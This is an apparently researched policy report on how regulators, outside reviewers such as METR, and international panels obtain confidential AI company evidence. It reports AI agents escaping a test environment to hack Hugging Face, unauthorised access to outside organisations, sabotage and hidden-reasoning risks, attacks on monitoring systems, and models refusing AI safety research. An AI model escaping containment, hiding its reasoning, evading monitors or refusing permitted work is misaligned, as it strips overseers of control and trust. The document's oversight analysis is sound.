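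Two incidents that summer were a more serious test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. A treaty panel such as the Stockholm committee would have had to rely only on the volunteered documents.

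The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts testing before release outside the AI Office's authority. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This uncertainty matters beyond these two cases because developers do much of their dangerous-capability testing before release. If the lawyers are right, a developer may have to describe the test results in its model report but not what went wrong during the tests.

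On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. It was preparing formal proceedings that could begin that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

If documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under a regulation that came into force on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that runs the model. Evaluators can receive every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. They can also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. These powers go well beyond those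 of OPCW inspectors at a chemical plant.

The same regulation also protects the evaluators' secrets from the company. A developer that logs the evaluators' questions could work out what they are testing for, and might train its next model to pass. The Commission can therefore require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal the evaluators' activity.

Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow suitable security procedures. When the Commission judges their independence, it considers any contract they had with an AI company in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may raise reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto one.

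### Who decides an EU secrecy claim

Article 78, the Act's general rule on confidentiality, requires everyone who helps apply the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, "including source code" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). It makes an exception where EU trade secrets law already permits disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, from the Act's preamble, adds public and national security to the interests authorities must protect. An authority may therefore have to keep a pathogen test secret even if the company that ran it is willing to publish it.

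Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised Article 78 as lopsided, arguing that a company can often block access simply by asserting confidentiality, while a regulator may disclose only what is strictly necessary. The point about regulators seems to rest on a misreading, because the Act uses "strictly necessary" to limit the data an authority may request, not the data it may disclose. But the point about companies identified a real gap, since Article 78 does not require them to prove that something is a trade secret and does not specify who checks.

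The August 2026 regulation partly fills the gap. Once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can set a deadline for a company to:

- identify each passage it considers confidential, and the people or companies from whom it should be kept;
- justify the claim document by document;
- supply a redacted version with a short description of every deletion.

If the company does not comply, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds that an overriding interest favours disclosure, it tells the company and gives it a week to object. It can then overrule those objections in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. Unlike a submitter under the Stockholm code, the company cannot take the document back.

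This procedure applies only to documents obtained for formal proceedings. It does not clearly cover model reports, or replies to ordinary requests such as those of August and October 2026. For these documents, the authority that holds them presumably decides what to release, without a set procedure for testing the company's confidentiality claim.

The regulation also covers cases where a company under investigation wants to see evidence from a competitor. The Commission can show the unredacted file to a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the company under investigation. They may not tell their client what they read. An adviser who takes a job with that company or another in the same market within three years of the investigation must notify the Commission and guarantee that they no longer have access to the file. In exceptional cases, the Commission can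 withhold a document even from these advisers if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the company's right to defend itself.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the Stockholm Convention's rule that health and safety information cannot be confidential. A member of the public could request a model report under the EU's general law on access to documents, which also covers the Commission's AI files. But the emissions rule that opened the glyphosate studies to the public would be little help, because hacking instructions or a plan for a pathogen are unlikely to count as emissions. The Commission would therefore still weigh the developer's commercial interests against the public's interest in disclosure.

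EU governments do not receive the reports automatically either. A national authority can ask a developer for its technical documentation and, when investigating a product that uses an AI model, can ask the AI Office for information on that model. Unlike parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states have no right to be routinely sent all the information they might need to check on developers.

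*Article 78* allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality and the exchange complies with trade agreements. It does not require the company's consent. But a country without such an arrangement cannot receive the report, even if the model has caused an incident there. The provision covers only regulators, so an international panel could not use it to obtain documents.

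### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. It is the closest working counterpart in AI to a treaty's technical panel, although it serves a single regulator. Like a treaty panel, it consists of scientists acting in a personal capacity, depends on companies' information, and leaves decisions to others.

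The Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and most work at universities. Eleven come from outside the European Economic Area, including from the United States, Britain and China. Members may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations of interest are public, which is a stricter rule than the ozone panel's.

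The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Each member signs a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information. They are also subject to the professional secrecy clause in the EU's founding treaties, which continues to bind them after they leave. The regulation mentions dismissal as a penalty for a breach but sets no fine. (National courts may be able to impose other penalties.)

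The panel cannot demand documents from a company. To obtain them, it has to go through several steps:

1. The Commission appoints one member as rapporteur for a task, usually with two others as contributors.
2. At least a third of the panel, which is 20 members, authorises the rapporteur to make a request.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the information and that the request asks for no more than necessary.
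4. The AI Office weighs the request against the need to protect trade secrets. It has two weeks from receiving a complete request, and must give reasons if it refuses.
5. If the office agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company.
6. The rapporteur promises to use the answer only for the stated purpose and describes how they will keep it safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

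A company that receives the resulting request must answer it or risk a fine, which gives this panel more power over companies than any treaty panel discussed so far. The panel's weakness is that the AI Office controls its evidence at almost every step. This may not matter while the two agree, but if the panel suspected that the office had been too lenient with a company, it would need the office's permission to see the documents that could prove it. The office must regularly report to the AI Board, which represents the member states, on the requests it has received and how it decided them, so governments would see a pattern of refusals.

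Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members have to rely on those three people's account, which the secrecy rules may keep vague. The Stockholm code does not limit access in this way. Limiting access to three people reduces the risk of leaks, and a leak of an AI company's security measures could do more damage than a leaked production figure. But scientific advice depends on experts correcting each other, and three people could misread an evaluation without anyone noticing.

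The problem is greatest for the panel's strongest power, the qualified alert. The panel can send one to the AI Office on its own initiative if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must identify the developer's contact point and state the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. At least half the panel plus one, or 31 members, must vote for it. If the evidence came from confidential documents, at least 28 of those 31 would be voting without having read them.

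An alert can lead the AI Office to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. As the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, it can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which triggers the duties in Article 55. The office has two weeks to respond once the alert is complete. It must inform the AI Board before acting, but it can close an alert without informing the board, and the regulation does not require it to give the panel its reasons.

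The panel's opinions and recommendations are public unless publishing them would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not mention publishing alerts. Nor does it require a redacted version of an opinion or a public note that one exists, so outsiders might not learn that the panel had given a warning. The panel can hold hearings with companies and others, and the Commission must publish the conclusions of those hearings. Information that a company presents at a hearing reaches all the panel's members at once.

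By late 2026 the panel had only begun its work. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, models that are hard to monitor and AI that improves itself. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. At its meeting on 23 November the panel discussed its first projects, on subjects including evaluations, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Commission reported no alert.

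Contributing questions in this way is much quicker than the formal procedure, and probably more useful at this stage. But it gives the members no right to read the answers. They would need the AI Office to share them, on whatever terms it considered compatible with Article 78.

### California's SB 53

California relies more on publication. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

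SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the report accompanying a model's release, often called a system card, can meet this requirement. The public therefore always receives at least a summary of the results under SB 53, whereas the EU code requires one only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

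The developer may redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. A reader can therefore at least see that something is missing, unlike when a submitter withdraws a study under the Stockholm code. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years, according to LexBlog.

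The developer decides what to redact without prior approval from any official. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but to show that a redaction was unnecessary, the attorney general would have to obtain the original, presumably through an ordinary investigation. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban may protect against selective disclosure better than the limits on redaction do, because a summary can mislead readers even if nothing in it is redacted.

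Other reports go to California in confidence. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California may learn more about such use than the EU's AI Office, because the EU's exemption for research makes it uncertain how much that office can find out. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury.

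However, the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so if a model escaped from a test and hacked another company, that would probably not count as a loss of control incident. It might still count as an incident if the model had deceived its developer to get around the controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

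According to CalMatters' *SB 53*, the public cannot use the California Public Records Act to obtain incident reports, assessments of the risk from internal use or reports by employees who raise concerns. The exemption covers a whole report, so nobody has to separate its trade secrets from the rest. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish combined, anonymous figures on incidents each year. So few companies are large enough to be covered that readers may often be able to guess which one a figure refers to. EPA faced the same problem when it published combined stocks of methyl bromide.

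Under California's SB 53, state officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. Foreign governments and international bodies are not among the permitted recipients. If an incident in California revealed a danger to people in Kenya, SB 53 would give the state no express authority to send the report there, although the federal government might pass on a warning.

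### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. That version would have given officials more information. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. An independent auditor would also have checked each developer's compliance every year and written a report for publication with redactions.

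Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows California's law, which has no yearly audit and requires developers only to keep their unredacted documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Companies therefore don't have to write two sets of documents, but readers will learn little from the New York documents that they couldn't learn from the California ones.

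New York also allows redactions on the same grounds as California, and a developer must justify its redactions and keep records of them. As in California, the developer makes the first decision about what to redact, and no category of safety information is excluded from redaction. New York's general freedom of information law lets officials withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. That exception already covers much of what a developer would want to protect in a confidential report.

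New York does have a specialised supervisor, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will receive incident reports and confidential risk assessments and can issue rules to implement the act. Those rules could specify what a developer must write to justify a redaction, which neither state's law spells out. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to handling confidential company files.

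The office may also accept federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. That would spare companies from reporting twice, but New York might then depend on a federal agency to pass on the reports. The federal government could also try to invalidate the state laws entirely. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override both laws, and a court could block them.

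## Outside reviewers of AI companies' unpublished results

EU and American laws require AI companies to send some confidential reports to regulators, but give independent scientists no right to read them. A scientist who wants to see a company's unpublished results usually needs an invitation. The company chooses what to show, and an agreement with the scientist sets what they may disclose. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, has accepted several such invitations and describes the terms in its reports.

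### METR's review of a sabotage report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, examined whether Claude Opus 4 and similar models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic asked METR to check the argument and released METR's review with the report.

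According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on 20 August 2025, when a small team received the full draft with its proposed redactions. The team also read an internal critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing group, samples from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It could question staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, another testing group that had examined an early version of the model.

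METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that METR had heard about every unusual feature that would make the model much more capable. The checklist is public, without Anthropic's answers. To test those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication and found no substantial inconsistency.

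Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, but if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. In one of its checklist answers, Anthropic said that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who accepted it would have repeated an error.

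Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in "effective compute" between models, a measure that counts better training methods as well as extra computing power, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. METR acknowledged at the time that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### An opinion on the redactions

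Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, a step the Stockholm code does not provide for. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the status of internal research. The public report marks each redaction where it occurs, and METR confirmed this, so readers know the rest of the text is complete. METR thought the redactions were reasonable because the details could plausibly help competitors and would add little to public understanding.

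The redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned the effective compute used for Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a sentence or so describing the kind of evidence it had shared. Readers therefore know that METR saw an estimate and accepted the conclusion, but they cannot judge the estimate themselves.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR also sent its text to Anthropic before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues and the published version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. That is a good result, but readers can no longer see how METR would have judged the first draft of Anthropic's report.

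OpenAI has made similar arrangements. According to Sato, a METR staff member, METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions.

### Terms of the 2026 reviews

For 2026, METR's *Updates* lists several further reviews, as well as exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The terms of these reviews and exercises varied a good deal.

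| METR's work | What it could see | What companies could do to METR's text | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Check it for confidential information | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Full report, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Redact it or veto publication | A detail about changes in training |
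| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models and a wide range of other information | Redact or anonymise their own information, or leave the project | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| Research speed assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

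METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions to its report, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It also said that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside.

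The review also corrected possible misreadings of the published results. In its report, Anthropic said that none of 16 employees surveyed believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Its separate system card showed that five had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic told METR privately that experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower than the published score, which would mean the score made the model look more dangerous than it was.

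METR withdrew several criticisms after Anthropic privately gave it explanations. It marked those places in the review but sometimes left out the explanation. It also published its reviews of both the original report and the revised version, so readers could see which criticisms the revisions had answered.

A report can fail to support its conclusions even without redactions. METR (2026) found in May that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR noted in its updated review that the report contained no specific redactions.

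The pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the reviewers more editorial freedom. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that no company had the right to approve the public report. But a company could leave at any point before it had approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its results. The Stockholm code leaves the same gap when a submitter withdraws a study.

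METR disclosed that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It said it did this partly because it needed good relations with the companies. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure makes them easier to assess. But a reviewer that depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient even if the company doesn't pay it.

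### When most of the evidence stays secret

In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings. A lighter review published five days later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was still done under the old terms, and the reviewers had only the internal report to work from.

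METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how little of what outside reviewers see may reach the public. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI did some of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks without payment. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

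Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason for the redactions, which was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it used that right to print a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

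The public version's benchmark analysis gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Readers therefore can't tell how much the unpublished evidence should raise their confidence in a figure near two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's own remark that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

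Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

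In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. To judge whether METR or Anthropic is right about the threshold, outsiders need the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much evidence as they can. Cotra accepts that outsiders have to trust a reviewer not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust its scientific judgement, because the methods for measuring AI risks are too new. Published evidence also lets outsiders judge the reviewer, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

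### Testing by the British and American governments

The UK and the United States each have an institute that tests AI models, mostly by agreement with the companies. The US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, set out its terms for publication in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and security-related information.

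The British institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models that it identified only by colour. It reported that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but not which companies had made them. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports that named the models tested, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave their scores. Both reports appeared after the models went on sale, about four weeks later for Claude and two for o1, so they could not inform a public debate about whether to release them.

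Both institutes have since had deeper access for some tests. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had given them versions of its systems with and without safeguards, and documents describing known weaknesses. The institutes found ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic itself described the resulting fixes. In such cases the public depends on the company's account of what the government found.

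A company can also mention a government's test without explaining the result. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 said that earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the British institute's tests, and that the new model refused much less. METR wanted to know why, and Anthropic explained privately. METR then dropped its objection without repeating the explanation.

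METR's recent reviews generally open by stating what the company could change. The institutes' joint reports gave no comparable account, so it is harder to tell how much the companies influenced the text. But a government institute does not need a company's goodwill for funding, and it can handle classified information that METR could not.

These arrangements favour some governments over others. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to be open about their risk assessments unless this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. The companies should still share details they cannot publish with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments". A country with neither a leading AI company nor a testing institute may receive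 only the public version. Countries without a pesticide dossier of their own are in a similar position.

### One model, two scores

The results that companies do publish are often single scores, which can mislead even if they are accurate. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

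The difference comes from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other uses features of the provider's own service to preserve the model's reasoning between steps and condense long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

The effect was even larger for the previous version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on the standard setup, for $26,000, and 99.9% with the provider's features, for $19,000. ARC Prize released both figures on launch day, but OpenAI's announcement relied on the higher one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

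OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the higher figure. It told The Decoder that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize answered that fair comparisons need one standard method without provider-specific settings.

A panel that wants to know what people could do with a model, including anything dangerous, should look at results from the best setup those people can use. A panel comparing two companies should use the same setup for both, because the choice of setup can reverse the ranking. For example, ARC Prize's table puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7%, but Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, with 79% by Mowshowitz's account against 70.3%.

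### The best of 27 variants

A company can also run a test many times and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These companies could test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

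Suppose that a company has 27 variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 70. Each measured score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. For a single variant the errors cancel out on average, so its expected score is 70. But the company publishes the highest of 27 scores, and the largest of 27 random draws from a bell curve lies about two standard deviations above the middle on average. The expected published score is therefore:

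70 + (2.0 × 2) = about 74

No variant has a true score above 70, and the company measured each one honestly. A single variant would score 74 or more only about 2% of the time, but with 27 variants there is a 46% chance that at least one does. The winner's expected score on a second test would be 70.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Singh and colleagues tried to measure the rest by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but anyone with access could repeat the experiment.

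LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it invited all companies to submit more models, and that one company's decision to run more tests did not make the site unfair to others. It also saw no sense in showing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but it would not remove the upward error that comes from publishing the highest of several scores. The site could remove that error by scoring the winning model only on new votes, if it collected enough of them.

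Meta also earned its high score with an experimental Llama 4 variant tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Nobody outside the company could have discovered the 26 other variants from the published score, just as European regulators could not tell from a dossier that a pesticide study was missing.

### What companies withhold about training

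The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on how much they disclose about their best-known models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31.

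The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models after release. The index had added companies and changed some indicators since the previous edition, so the fall in the average overstates or understates the real change by an unknown amount. A high score shows only that a company discloses a lot, and a secretive company can still produce a safe model.

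*Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that only nine of the 30 developers it examined reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests they cited, a detail that matters when interpreting the results.

### Why companies keep these details secret

Anthropic says it does not publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The security concern is strongest for records of dangerous tests and descriptions of safeguards. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the next model's training data.

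The commercial reason is strongest for training methods. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions in November made METR's work harder to check. He argued, however, that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is partly a safety argument if faster progress across the industry is dangerous. It is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives without seeing the redacted passages.

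Cotra answers that rivals need to learn some of these details. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share information privately, so they learn about each other's safety practices mostly from public reports, which seldom give enough detail for them to copy those practices. This is a good argument for publishing how a company monitors its models, but a much weaker one for publishing a method that makes training more efficient.

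Every reviewer is also another place secrets could leak from. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. METR (2026) described two incidents in a separate security update. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its security spending.

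### Which details a panel needs

A panel can interpret most test results without learning how to build the model.

| Detail | Why it matters | What would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Test setup | It can move a score from 70% to 100% | The tools, memory and settings used |
| Number of attempts | The best of many results is too high on average | The number of variants and runs, with all their scores |
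| Overlap with training data | The model may have memorised answers | A separate score for questions it had not seen |
| Computing power | It shows how far one model's results apply to the next, and what a result cost | A rough ratio to an earlier model, and the amount used in the test |

A company can easily report how much a test overlaps with its training data without revealing that data. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of which were in the training data. If the model answers all 20 of those correctly and 48 of the other 80, its published score is 68%, but its score on new questions is 60%. A panel needs the 60% figure and a description of how the company searched for overlap, but not the training documents themselves.

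The number of attempts matters for each question as well as for each variant. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of tries will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. The 65% figure is the relevant one for someone who can keep trying.

Details about computing power are the hardest of the four to obtain because companies regard them as commercially sensitive. Yet they were among the few redacted details that affected METR's conclusions in 2025. In the 2026 review, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it closely resembled its predecessor. METR knew from private correspondence how much the scale and training had changed, and thought the change was too large for the older model's behaviour to be very reassuring. A reader without that information could not have made this objection with any confidence.

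A panel would seldom need the source code, the model's weights, the exact mixture of training data, the names of data suppliers or the settings of the training process. These are also among the details that would help a competitor most. Some training details do matter, such as whether training penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, because this affects how far anyone can trust the reasoning it writes down. But a panel could first ask the company about this and request the training records only if it had reason to doubt the answer.

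## Confidential company evidence for an international AI panel

To learn how a company set up its tests, how often it ran them and how much computing power it used, a panel would need a way to receive the answers in confidence. Three international bodies now assess advanced AI or organise joint tests of it, but none appears to have published a procedure for accepting a company's confidential file. The Stockholm committee has had such a procedure since 2007.

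### What international bodies can receive now

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to a treaty's technical panel, although it serves United Nations (UN) members rather than parties to a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established it. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that members serve in a personal capacity and that the UN does not review or approve their findings.

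The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the task of synthesising and analysing existing research, according to its July preliminary report (2026). Existing research need not be published, so the panel could probably consider a company's unpublished trial. But its task does not allow it to demand the trial from the company or commission its own. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military subjects. The panel reads this as excluding the malicious use of biological technology as far as it concerns the military domain, so some of the most sensitive AI evaluations might fall outside its remit.

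Panel members are UN experts on mission and have a general duty of discretion. Under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties* (2002), they promise in writing to act with "loyalty, discretion and conscience". They also promise not to take instructions from governments and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. A company deciding whether to send a file would want to know more, such as who would read it, where the panel would keep it and what would happen to it afterwards.

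So far the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI seems to have used unpublished company evidence only secondhand. Its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), examined the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. It lists its sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. Two METR staff members and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had collaborated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Jackson and Ford called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Any limit on what METR could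 examine also limited the UN panel, which had no access of its own.

The brief's emphasis also drew criticism. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model, and criticised the panel's own "structural opacity". A panel that relied on confidential company files would find both complaints harder to answer, because readers could not tell whether it had adopted the company's account or reached the same view independently.

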